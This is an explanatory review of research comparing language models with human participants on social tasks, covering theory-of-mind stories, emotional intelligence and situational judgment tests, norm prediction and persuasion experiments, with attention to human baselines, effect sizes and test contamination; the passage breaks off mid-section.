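# Can language models match or exceed humans at social and interpersonal tasks? What the evidence shows

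## What is being compared, and with which humans

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now outscore the human participants on several text-based social tasks, including writing replies that strangers rate as empathic and changing people's minds about policy. Whether a model outscores humans, and by how much, depends on the task, which humans the researchers recruited and what they measured. It is much less clear how months of talking to these systems affect users.

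A language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Much of that text is people writing to and about other people, so psychologists soon wanted to know how well these models handle social situations. They began with written tests designed for children and adults, and researchers have since moved on to live conversations, persuasion contests and studies that run for weeks. The people a model is compared with in such a study are its human baseline.

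### Three abilities under one name

"Social skill" covers at least three things: understanding a situation, replying well, and achieving an outcome. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has not phoned since their father's funeral. A reader may understand that she is hurt and half suspects her sister blames her for something. The reader may also write her a good reply, and that reply may help her sleep better that night or lead her to phone her sister. Researchers usually check understanding against an answer key. They often ask third parties, rather than the recipient, to judge the reply, but evidence of the outcome has to come from the woman herself.

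*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) divides emotional intelligence more finely, into sensing an emotion, explaining it, responding to it and adapting over time. Sensing and explaining both belong to understanding.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the next. The first, which psychologists call theory of mind, is working out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and predicting their behavior from it. Many models have done well at inferring mental states but badly at predicting behavior from them. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models excerpts from real counseling, emotional-support and persuasion conversations. When the models had to pick a speaker's belief, emotion or level of trust from four options, most got at least 80% right. *DialToM* then withheld the conversation,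 supplied only a written profile of the speaker's mental states, and had the models choose which of four continuations fitted the profile. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on the same task, so this gap is not a fixed property of language models. The task is also unusual, because people rarely have to predict a conversation they have not seen. The models' scores rose as the researchers restored the context. Still, *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) found a similar gap in a different setting when it tested 16 models that process images as well as text. The models did not reliably turn what they could express about other agents' beliefs into coordinated action.

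A good reply may do little to help its recipient. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner and told them which one they had. Human and AI listeners were given the same instruction to be supportive. Participants rated the AI's support as superior only if they had originally chosen the AI. People who choose an AI probably differ in other ways from people who don't, so the choice itself may not be the whole cause. Either way, how people experience support depends partly on what they bring to the exchange, which a third-party rater reading the transcript would miss.

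The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model can change someone's mind without having worked out what that person thinks. The best evidence comes from a game designed to test this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target starts out missing four of the nine relevant facts. If it learns all of them, it will pick a proposal the persuader does not want, so the persuader has to reveal only the right ones. In one condition the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the other the persuader has to ask.

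The first target was a bot that responded only to facts bearing on its assigned values and never volunteered anything. When the target's mind was hidden, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 6% of games and human persuaders in 29%. Disclosing facts at random would succeed about 10% of the time or less. When the persuaders were shown the same information, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and humans in 22%. So o3 could use a description of the target's mind very well, but did not seek out that information when it was hidden.

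Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people acting on their own opinions. In the hidden condition, o3 persuaded them 43% of the time and human persuaders 37%, a difference well within chance. In the open condition, o3 did clearly better, at 94% to 54%. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed far more facts. Unlike the bot, real people tend to volunteer what they care about and don't mind being told things they don't need to know.

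That last experiment included only 41 games for o3 after exclusions, and o3 dates from April 2025. The researchers also acknowledge that o3 may have failed with the bot more because it was weak at multi-step planning, or had trouble with an unhelpful partner, than because it didn't understand other minds. Whatever the reason for that failure, o3 did succeed with people, so winning a persuasion contest is poor evidence of theory of mind.

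### Which humans

The claim that a model is "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans. In a hypothetical test, people and a model answer messages from upset people, and raters score the answers from 0 to 100. The model scores 72. The researchers can compare that with the scores of 40 strangers recruited online, 10 paid counselors, or a few friends of the people who wrote the messages.

| Human baseline | Score | Does the model's 72 beat it? |
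|---|---|---|
| Average stranger | 61 | Yes |
| Average of the strangers and counselors together | 64 | Yes |
| Average paid professional | 76 | No |
| Average friend | 80 | No |
| Best individual | 91 | No |

All five verdicts are correct, but an abstract has room for only one. The group average is the least stable because it depends on the mix of people sampled. With 10 strangers and 40 counselors, it would be 73, and the model would score below "the average human" even though no answers had changed.

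Real human baselines vary about as much. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants had to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, got about 69% right, whether or not they described themselves as experts in English. Local students got 80.8%, though English was their second language and the crowd workers' first. A model that scored 75% would have done better than the crowd workers but worse than the students.

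A "best human" score can be a composite of several people's work. In *SEER* (2025), a test of finding the words in a passage that carry an emotion, many models beat the average crowd worker, but only one beat the "best" human, slightly and on one of two tasks. Three people marked each passage, and the researchers built the "best" score by keeping, for each one, the attempt closest to the answer key. No single annotator necessarily did that well overall, so the score is a harsh standard for a model that gets one attempt.

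An expert baseline can also be very small. Yadav and colleagues describe a stark gap between humans and AI on their forecasting task. The human result comes from a professional counselor and one of the paper's expert co-authors, answering 20 questions. Those questions came from the set left after human checking removed nearly half.

Comparisons with professionals have a further problem, because much of a professional's skill lies in knowing the case. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of empathy in written replies, and AI scored higher in most of them. The professionals were writing to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two. Most of the others tested a clinician's single reply to a stranger, often on a public forum, which is a small part of a clinician's job.

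Effort also affects the comparison, because crowd workers on a flat fee may not try very hard, and a model could beat them only because they are bored. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which paying people to write better supportive messages did not narrow the gap, which counts against boredom as the main explanation there. The most thorough response to this concern so far comes from persuasion research. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered prizes of up to £1,000 and recruited ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. AI out-persuaded every group.

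These studies don't compare chatbots with friends. The persuaders in that contest and the human listeners in the emotional-support experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. For most people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot at midnight is a friend or nobody, and a comparison with a stranger doesn't show how a chatbot compares with either.

Reporting rules could help here. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state how many people formed the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. The same requirements could apply to tests of social tasks.

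### Reading the numbers

Studies of empathy and support use different rating scales, so reviewers convert their results to a standardized mean difference, written d or SMD. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores:

d = (average AI score − average human score) / standard deviation

A d of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. Few people have a feel for that, but it converts into odds. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. Draw one AI reply and one human reply at random and subtract the human score from the AI score. The result also follows a bell curve. Its average is the gap between the groups, and its spread is √2 times the original, because the variances of two independent draws add. The AI reply wins whenever the result is above zero, and the probability of that is

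P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For d = 0.5, d/√2 is 0.354 and P is about 0.64. A random AI reply outscores a random human reply about 64% of the time, and the human reply still wins 36 times in 100. Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies, found a d of 0.87 in ChatGPT's favor and put the chance of the higher empathy rating at 73%, which is what the formula gives.

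Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These correspond to about a 56%, 64% and 71% chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that the labels are arbitrary, since a treatment that reliably reduced suicides with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

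The percentages help interpret d, but they are only approximate. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) generated thousands of artificial data sets, some with lopsided scores or unequal spreads. The estimates of d remained good, but the probability derived from d was often biased. Eight of the 15 empathy studies used a single question with five possible scores, where ties are common and a bell curve is a rough fit at best. The value of d also depends on the spread of scores. A half-point lead over a varied group of humans might be a d of 0.5, and the same lead over a group half as varied would be a d of 1.

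Persuasion researchers mostly report effects in percentage points (pp), the difference from a control group on a 0 to 100 scale. If agreement with a policy ends up at 52 among people who talked to a persuader and at 42 among comparable people who did not, the effect is 10 pp.

An active control is a comparison group that also has a conversation, but on a neutral topic. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so that they would not mistake the effect of chatting and then answering the questions again for persuasion.

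Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

Blinding means keeping participants or raters from knowing whether a human or an AI produced the words. This isolates the quality of the text, but it is unlike ordinary use, where people generally know what they are talking to.

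### Five questions for every study

1. Which humans? The useful details are how many there were, how the researchers found and paid them, and whether they would ever do this task in ordinary life.
2. Who scored the result? It may have been an answer key, a third-party rater, the recipient, or an automated judge, meaning another language model. Howcroft and colleagues point to earlier findings that health professionals and patients rate empathy differently, and every rater in the studies they reviewed was an observer.
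3. Did people know the source? In several experiments that Shi and colleagues cite, the label "AI" on a reply was enough to lower satisfaction and perceived empathy.
4. Was it text only? Face, voice and timing carry much of human emotion, and Parks and colleagues argue that a text-only test measures something narrower, which they call "linguistic affective competence". A model can pass it and still be untested on a trembling voice.
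5. How long did it last? The support conversations in the choice experiments ran for five minutes, and the policy conversations in the persuasion contest for a median of 14. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their persuadees, the people whose minds the persuaders had tried to change, five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone.

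## Written tests of social understanding

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to give both the same test. Researchers present short stories about social situations, ask questions about each story, and mark the answers against a key.

### How a keyed test works

The best-known kind of item is the false-belief story:

> Nadia puts two concert tickets in the desk drawer and takes the dog out. While she is away, her roommate Tom moves the tickets to a tin on the shelf. Nadia comes back and wants the tickets. Where will she look first?

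"The drawer" earns one point and "the tin" earns none. The tickets really are in the tin, so readers who answer from their own knowledge get it wrong. Researchers usually add a control version in which Tom moves something else and leaves the tickets where they are, so the correct answer is still "the drawer".

A faux pas story is harder:

> Omar bakes a cake for the office party and sets it down among the store-bought ones. Grace arrives, tries a slice and tells him, "Skip this one, it tastes like cardboard." Omar asks if she would like some coffee.

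Four questions follow. Did someone say something they should not have said? (Yes.) What was it? (That the cake tastes like cardboard.) What had Omar brought? (A cake he baked.) Did Grace know that Omar had baked it? (No.) Under the traditional rule, a reader earns the point only by answering all four correctly. The last question is the important one because the story never states what Grace knew, so the reader has to infer it from the fact that people rarely insult a cake in front of the person who baked it.

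A situational judgment test describes a problem and offers several ways to handle it:

> You and a colleague are giving a presentation tomorrow. He has not finished his half, and tells you he was up all night with a sick child. What should you do, and what should you not do?
>
> a) Offer to take two of his slides, and agree on a time this evening to go through the rest.
> b) Tell your manager that he has not done his share.
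> c) Finish his half yourself without telling him.
> d) Ask whether you can both present next week instead.

Suppose a panel of experts rates each option's effectiveness from 1 to 5, and the averages for (a) to (d) are 4.6, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.2. The answer key then lists (a) as best and (b) as worst. A test-taker earns a point for each match, loses a point for each reversal (marking (b) as best or (a) as worst), and gets nothing for a middle option. Someone who marks (a) as best and (c) as worst scores 1 out of 2. Someone who marks (b) as best and (a) as worst scores −2.

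The answer to the ticket story follows from its facts, but the answer to the presentation problem is the average opinion of a panel, so a high score on that problem means agreement with the panel.

### Stories about what people know

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is an early and careful comparison of people with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. It used five tests, which covered false beliefs, faux pas, hints (working out what a character wants from an indirect remark), irony, and "strange stories", in which the reader explains why a character said something untrue, such as a white lie or a double bluff. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats. For comparison, about 50 people took each test online.

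| Test | GPT-4 against people | GPT-3.5 against people | LLaMA2-70B against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level, near perfect | Level, near perfect | Level, near perfect |
| Hinting | Higher | Level | Lower |
| Irony | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Strange stories | Higher | Level | Lower |
| Faux pas | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The last row is odd because the weakest of the three models outscored humans on the test where GPT-4 scored below them. Strachan and colleagues scored only the final question of each faux pas story, which asked what the speaker knew. GPT-4 could tell that the listener would feel hurt, but when asked whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, it usually replied that the story did not give enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

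The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might have generated the right interpretation along with others but been unable to rank them. Or it might have ranked them correctly but declined to commit to one, which they called hyperconservatism. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right, which favors the third explanation.

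In a faux pas story, the speaker never knows the fact that makes the remark hurtful, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with three possible endings. In the cake story, Grace might call the cake cardboard, which implies she doesn't know Omar made it, ask where the coffee is, which is neutral, or ask Omar whether he used his grandmother's recipe, which implies she knows. GPT-4's answers changed with the ending in the same direction as those of 900 new human participants. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge. It probably outscored people on the original test because it tended to assume ignorance.

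Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models making unsupported claims. That is plausible, though they could not inspect the model to check. GPT-4 lost marks for reading the question more literally than people do, but its caution is defensible because the story doesn't establish what the speaker knew.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models already get perfect scores on some of these tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100% on false-belief stories, including second-degree ones about what one character thinks another believes. It also answered and justified every question on the strange stories correctly. Williams and Rosman had already reported perfect scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a revised version of the strange stories in *Heartificial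 Intelligence* (2025). They wrote that these models surpassed even the most capable human group, which consisted of 46 British eight-year-olds.

In a finer-grained version of the false-belief task, test-takers give the probability that the character will look in each container instead of naming one, so smaller differences can show up. Adults who know where the object really is tend to shift some probability toward that place, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put about 100% on the container where the character believed the object was, whether or not the story had revealed the true location. The older GPT-4o was erratic, putting 43% on that container in one condition and about 77% in others.

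### Choosing the best response

Knowing where Nadia will look is a different skill from knowing what to do about a colleague who has let you down. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested the second skill with a German teamwork test of 12 situations, built like the presentation item above. A panel of 109 team-development consultants, with nearly 16 years' experience on average, supplied the answer key. Scores can range from −24 to +24.

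Five chatbots took the test ten times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5, the assistant from you.com 16.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) 14.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 13.9. The human average was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 3.27. The first three chatbots outscored the human sample, and the other two did not differ significantly from it. Claude averaged about 1.6 standard deviations above the human mean.

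The 276 people were a demanding baseline. They were applicants for pilot training who took the test as part of a real selection procedure, so they had more reason to try hard than crowd workers usually do. Earlier research had also found that such applicants do particularly well on tests of this kind. But they were young and 87% male, so they don't represent people in general.

The human baseline is a bigger problem in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). Six models from late 2024, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, took five published tests ten times each and averaged 81%. People averaged 56%, but that figure came from the studies that first introduced the tests, which mostly used university students. In another part of the project, 467 online participants took the same tests, with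 short forms of the first two in the table below, and averaged 62%.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | Original human samples | Later online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| STEU | The emotion a character most likely feels | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that a longer story describes | 85% | 67% | 68% |
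| GECo Regulation | The thoughts you would have in a difficult moment at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | What you would do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The models lead in every row, but the size of the lead is far from settled. On the STEM, Schlegel and colleagues report a very large standardized mean difference (d) of 4.1. The original sample averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points, while the later participants averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 14. Measured against the later participants, the models' lead is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. This comparison is rough because the later participants took a shorter test, but the drop from 4.1 to 0.6 suggests that the lead depends heavily on the choice of sample. The lead on the STEU also varies with the sample. Williams and Rosman compared GPT-4o's 80% with 71% for psychology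 students at the University of Sydney. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored 71%, so it had no lead over those students.

The models' lead over the original samples is widest on the two GECo tests, at 30 points each, and the tests' wording may be part of the reason. On both, people choose what they themselves would think or do. Someone who tends to brood over criticism may honestly pick the brooding answer and lose points, even while knowing that brooding doesn't help. A model has no such habits to report, so it can pick the answer that looks best.

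A newer test found a smaller gap between models and people. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of spring 2026 on 137 items set in everyday Chinese life. Test-takers ranked three responses to each item from best to worst, and only a complete match with the experts' ranking counted, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8%, GPT-5.5 78.6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 74.7%, Qwen3.6-Plus 72.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 71.1%. The human average was 70.4%, from just 14 educated adults. The models' average lead was under 5 points, smaller than the difference between the best and worst models.

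People outscored the models on one of the test's 11 dimensions, communication, by 52% to 43%. The two strongest models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did worst on it. One item, about how to behave at a first meeting, included the option of bowing at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked that last, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in all three of their runs, and GPT-5.5 explained the bow as a sign of politeness. There were only 12 communication items, and nobody did well on them, so the human lead could easily shrink on a longer test.

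### Predicting the average opinion

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) claims that a model can predict social norms more accurately than every person in a sample. The researchers combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as reading in church, crying on a bus and laughing at a job interview. Coincidentally, 555 Americans also took part, and each rated 50 scenarios for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 9. Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and the researchers used the average as the correct answer.

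GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants did. GPT-5 missed by 0.81 and beat 99.1% of them. In this comparison, the models could answer to two decimal places, while people had to use whole numbers. With the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers, GPT-4.5 beat 99.6% of people and GPT-5 beat 97.8%. The paper's abstract reports GPT-4.5's unrounded result (100%) alongside GPT-5's rounded result (97.8%), which makes the gap between the two models look slightly larger than it is.

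However, the people gave their own ratings, while the researchers told the models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. That difference matters a great deal. Suppose five people rate humming on a bus as 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7. The average is 5, and their ratings differ from it by 3, 1, 0, 2 and 2, or 1.6 on average. None of them has made a mistake, since each reported an honest opinion. Yet a model that guesses 4.3 is off by only 0.7, which is closer to the average than four of the five people.

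The same thing happens on a larger scale. If ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average distance between one rating and the mean is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a typical person's own rating misses the mean rating by about 1.6. Someone who tries to predict the mean can in principle miss by almost nothing, because disagreement among people doesn't count against the prediction.

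A standard deviation of 2 is realistic here. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 for the scenario averages. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, so with 40 ratings the standard deviation is about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0.

Suppose all 555 participants understand the norms equally well and differ only in this ordinary scatter. Over 50 scenarios, their average misses would cluster around 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the luckiest participant would miss by about 1.1. A model that misses by 0.68 would then beat every participant without understanding the norms any better than they do. Real people vary more than this calculation assumes, and five of them beat GPT-5's 0.81.

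Strimling and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that people who rate how appropriate something is are reporting what they take the shared standard to be, so their ratings are also estimates of the norm. The argument has some merit, since a person who loves singing on buses can still know that most people dislike it and rate it accordingly. But some of the variation in ratings must reflect personal opinion, and the study cannot separate that from differences in how people perceive the norm. The researchers list the mismatch as a limitation and suggest having people predict the average too.

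For now, a small group of people is a fairer comparison. Averaging several people's ratings cancels much of their scatter, and on the assumptions above, GPT-4.5 did about as well as the average of six randomly chosen people, which is still useful. GPT-4.5's estimates also accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings across scenarios, and GPT-5's for 91%. These figures fit that result and don't depend on the human comparison.

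The models still made some errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, presumably because people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models that Strimling and colleagues tested rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling at the movies too low. The models' errors correlated with one another, at 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model is a weaker check than a second person would be.

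### Could the models have seen the answers?

A language model's training text may include a published test, its answer key, and articles discussing both. Researchers call this contamination, and it would make a high score very weak evidence of social understanding.

Researchers usually guard against familiarity with published tests by writing new items. Strachan and colleagues did this for the four published tests in their battery, and GPT-4 did about equally well on the old and new items. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it had done so badly on the old ones that familiarity can't have been helping it much. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used a test written entirely by hand and a new adult baseline. The questions nest one mental state inside another, as in "I think that you believe that she knows".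 GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at six levels of nesting.

Another option is to use a test with a private answer key. Mittelstädt and colleagues chose their test because its developers release the key only on request, which was especially important because some of the chatbots could search the web. The test's situations are public, but they don't reveal the answers without the experts' ratings. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, the models got their highest average, 86%, on GECo Regulation, whose items are copyrighted, so the researchers could not reprint them. Those items may still have been in the training data, but simple memorization would produce the opposite pattern.

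Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Human raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely match any of the originals. People found the new tests about as hard as the old ones overall, scoring 63% and 62%, and those who did well on one version tended to do well on the other. Some of the new tests worked less well, with people scoring 93% on the new STEM and only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends. A system that had only memorized the answers could not have written these tests, although ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the originals and the researchers had corrected its mistakes.

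Writing new items doesn't help if a model has learned the format. In both the ticket story and its control version, the right answer is the place where Nadia left the tickets, so a model could get full marks by always naming the first location, without understanding belief. Changing the tickets to a passport and the drawer to a suitcase would not prevent this. Strachan and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their new items are a weak check for false-belief and faux pas stories, and a much better one for hinting and the strange stories, where the answer is an open-ended explanation. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* contains the same warning about GPT-5's perfect false-belief score.

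In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend borrowing methods from research on animals and young children. Scientists in those fields rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time, and they require several kinds of evidence for theory of mind rather than a single passed test. For language models, that means changing the structure of the test stories as well as the names. Some models that pass the standard version fail when researchers do this.

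Outright memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of these results. However, models may still be using a learned template to solve the false-belief story, so a perfect score on it should count for less than a good score on the strange stories or the teamwork test.

### Whose judgment is in the key?

Situational judgment tests score answers by how closely they agree with a panel of experts, so a model that understood people better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Scoring "better than humans" on such a test only means agreeing with the experts more than the average test-taker did.

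An answer that differs from the panel's can still be reasonable. In the presentation item above, someone might think that secretly doing a colleague's work is worse than telling the manager, since it takes away his chance to do it himself. That person would lose a point. Parks and colleagues describe a study in which people reviewed STEU answers that a model had been marked wrong for and found some of them reasonable. In one of the teamwork test's 12 situations, none of the five chatbots picked the experts' best option in any of their 50 combined runs, though 59% of the pilot applicants did. The score can't show whether the chatbots share a blind spot or a defensible opinion.

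A consensus key may also favor models for the same reason the norms study did. The panel's answer averages the judgments of 109 people, which smooths out individual quirks. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may also tend toward the typical view, while each human test-taker draws on only one person's experience. The effect should be weaker here because test-takers choose from four options instead of estimating a number. Theory-based keys have a different weakness. The answers to GECo Management follow a published theory of conflict management, which a model could have learned from textbooks without seeing the test.

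The consensus that defines the right answers may also be culturally specific. Western experts set the correct answers for the teamwork test, and the five emotional intelligence tests come from Australia and Switzerland. High scores on them may partly reflect training text that is also mostly Western. NICE is a useful check because it has a Chinese setting, and models from American companies took the top two places on it. But it is weak evidence on its own, because two researchers wrote its items and its baseline comes from 14 people.

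The best defense of expert answer keys is that the models' errors look like near misses. When the chatbots in Mittelstädt and colleagues' study did not choose the keyed option, they mostly chose the next most suitable one. They chose the least suitable option in only about 1% of all choices. When they rated every option for effectiveness, their ratings correlated with the experts' at between 0.78 and 0.87. Agreement this close is hard to achieve by luck or through a quirk of the test format. The experts were consultants with 16 years' experience, whose advice most people would value even though it may be wrong in a particular conflict.

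### Tests built for people

Situational judgment tests are useful for assessing people because the scores predict job performance and teamwork, as follow-up studies of test-takers have shown. They predict these things because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who spots the tactful option on paper has usually spent years dealing with other people, and is probably fairly tactful in person. Models acquired their abilities differently, so theirs may not go together in the same way. Mittelstädt and colleagues say they don't know whether a chatbot with a higher score behaves more considerately outside the test. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. Across nine models, including GPT-5, those that excelled at identifying emotions often failed to be consistently empathetic in interaction.

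The same item can pose a different problem to a model than to a person. A false-belief story is hard for people because they know where the object is and have to set that knowledge aside. Strachan and colleagues point out that a system with no perspective of its own may have nothing to set aside. So GPT-5's lack of a curse-of-knowledge effect could mean that it is better than adults at taking another person's point of view, or that it doesn't have the difficulty that makes the task a test of that skill.

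Williams and Rosman gave models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report how they react to other people's feelings. GPT-4o scored 14 and Microsoft Copilot 0, against about 45 for psychology undergraduates. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have less affective empathy, meaning that they share other people's feelings less. But Parks and colleagues object to all tests of this kind, because first-person statements about one's feelings presuppose experience and a stable self. This objection applies to low scores as well as high ones, and a model could score 0 simply because it was trained to deny having feelings.

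Tests also differ in how well they separate one person from another. Psychologists measure this partly with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and rises when people who do well on some items also do well on the rest. A common minimum is 0.7. The teamwork test's alpha has ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, and four of the five emotional intelligence tests fell below 0.6 among Schlegel and colleagues' online participants. An individual's score on such a test therefore contains a lot of noise. Averages over hundreds of people are still sound, so the finding that the models beat the average holds, but a claim that a model outranks a given percentage of people is much less certain.

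None of this matters much if the aim is only to get good advice. A sensible suggestion about a colleague's unfinished slides is still sensible when it comes from a system that has never had a colleague, and Mittelstädt and colleagues think chatbots could become useful advisers for people who find social situations difficult. Inconsistent answers are more worrying for that purpose. On repeated runs of the teamwork test, Gemini and the you.com assistant sometimes marked the same option as the best thing to do in one run and the worst in another. Averaging ten runs hides this inconsistency, which matters because a person with a problem at work will probably ask only once.

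## The same abilities in altered, visual and interactive tasks

A model that has learned only the template of a false-belief story should fail when a small change to the story changes the right answer. Researchers have tested such changes since early 2023 and have since added pictures, games, and tasks in which the model has to act on the information it has. Models with near-perfect scores on the standard stories have very uneven results on these variations.

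### Small changes to a familiar story

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children on theory-of-mind stories. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. She should believe the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%.

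In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, so the label should not have fooled her, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag held chocolate. The probability was 98% when the story said that Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

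Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized a table, so nobody should average the results and credit it with 99% success at multiplication.

Current models do much better on the transparent bag, but not on every alteration. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* used new stories based on seven of Ullman's patterns, with two questions each, to test GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On the transparent container with a misleading label, three got full marks and Grok-3-mini lost half a point.

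Nearly all of the models failed on two other patterns. In one, somebody moves an object from one container to another while its owner is away, but both containers are transparent. In the other, the object is *on* a container instead of in it. Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The flower is in plain view, so he should know where it is. Every model scored zero on this pattern, and only GPT-5 got any credit on the transparent containers (half marks). In its reasoning, Claude labelled the flower story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

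These errors may have more to do with understanding the physical scene than with understanding minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that the models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize its contents.

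Claude provides the best test of whether reasoning helps, because the researchers could switch off its written reasoning. It earned 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without. In response to one story, Claude wrote without reasoning that a man who had just packed toys into a shoebox would believe the box held shoes, because of its label. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why. Reasoning did not improve its results on the two hardest patterns, and the researchers think reasoning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find.

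Neither Ullman nor the later researchers gave the altered stories to people. I expect most adults would get the transparent bag story right. I'm less sure about the flower story, because Ullman's version keeps the line that the owner doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a hurried reader might take that as a hint to name the old location.

### Predicting is one thing, acting another

All of these questions are about what a character believes or will do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to answer them literal theory of mind. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to another agent, and argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind.

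Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. To measure literal theory of mind, the researchers asked the model to predict each move and counted how often it was right. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the points a player gives up by not making the best reply:

regret = Σ (points from the best reply − points actually earned), summed over all rounds

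Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best reply earns 1 point per round. A player who plays the three moves equally often averages 0, so their regret is 1 point per round.

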